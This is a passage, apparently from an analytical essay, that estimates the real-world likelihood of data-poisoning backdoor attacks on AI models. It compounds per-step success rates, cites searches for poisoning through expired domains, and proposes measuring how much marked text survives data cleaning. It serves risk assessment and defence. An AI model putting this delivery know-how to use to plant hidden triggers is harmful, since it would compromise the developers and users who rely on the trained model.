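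Sandbox results can overstate the real risk because they skip steps that an attacker would have to complete. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time once it is in the model, but an outsider has a 5% chance of getting enough poison through the crawler and filters. The attack then has a 4.5% chance of working, before allowing for later training or for whether anyone supplies the trigger. Matsuoka grades laboratory demonstrations separately from real incidents and doesn't assume that a success rate from one experiment holds in another. In evidence up to August 2026, he found no public case of a complete attack from hidden implant to coordinated destruction. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison them. The only suspicious match was a reseller's domain that returned advertisements. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice,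 so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that attacks are rare.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different steps of an attack. Experiments may well understate how reliably poison works in a very large model and still overstate an outsider's chance of getting it into the training data. The argument that poison is hard to deliver is weak when a company trains on a dataset it downloaded.

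Developers could measure the missing survival rate, the share of poisoned text that gets through data cleaning, without publishing their filters. A developer could add harmless marked comments to copies of crawled pages before cleaning, then count how many remain in the final training set. It could then use the rate for its own pipeline instead of the 5.5% from one open pipeline, and the test would cost far less than pretraining another model.
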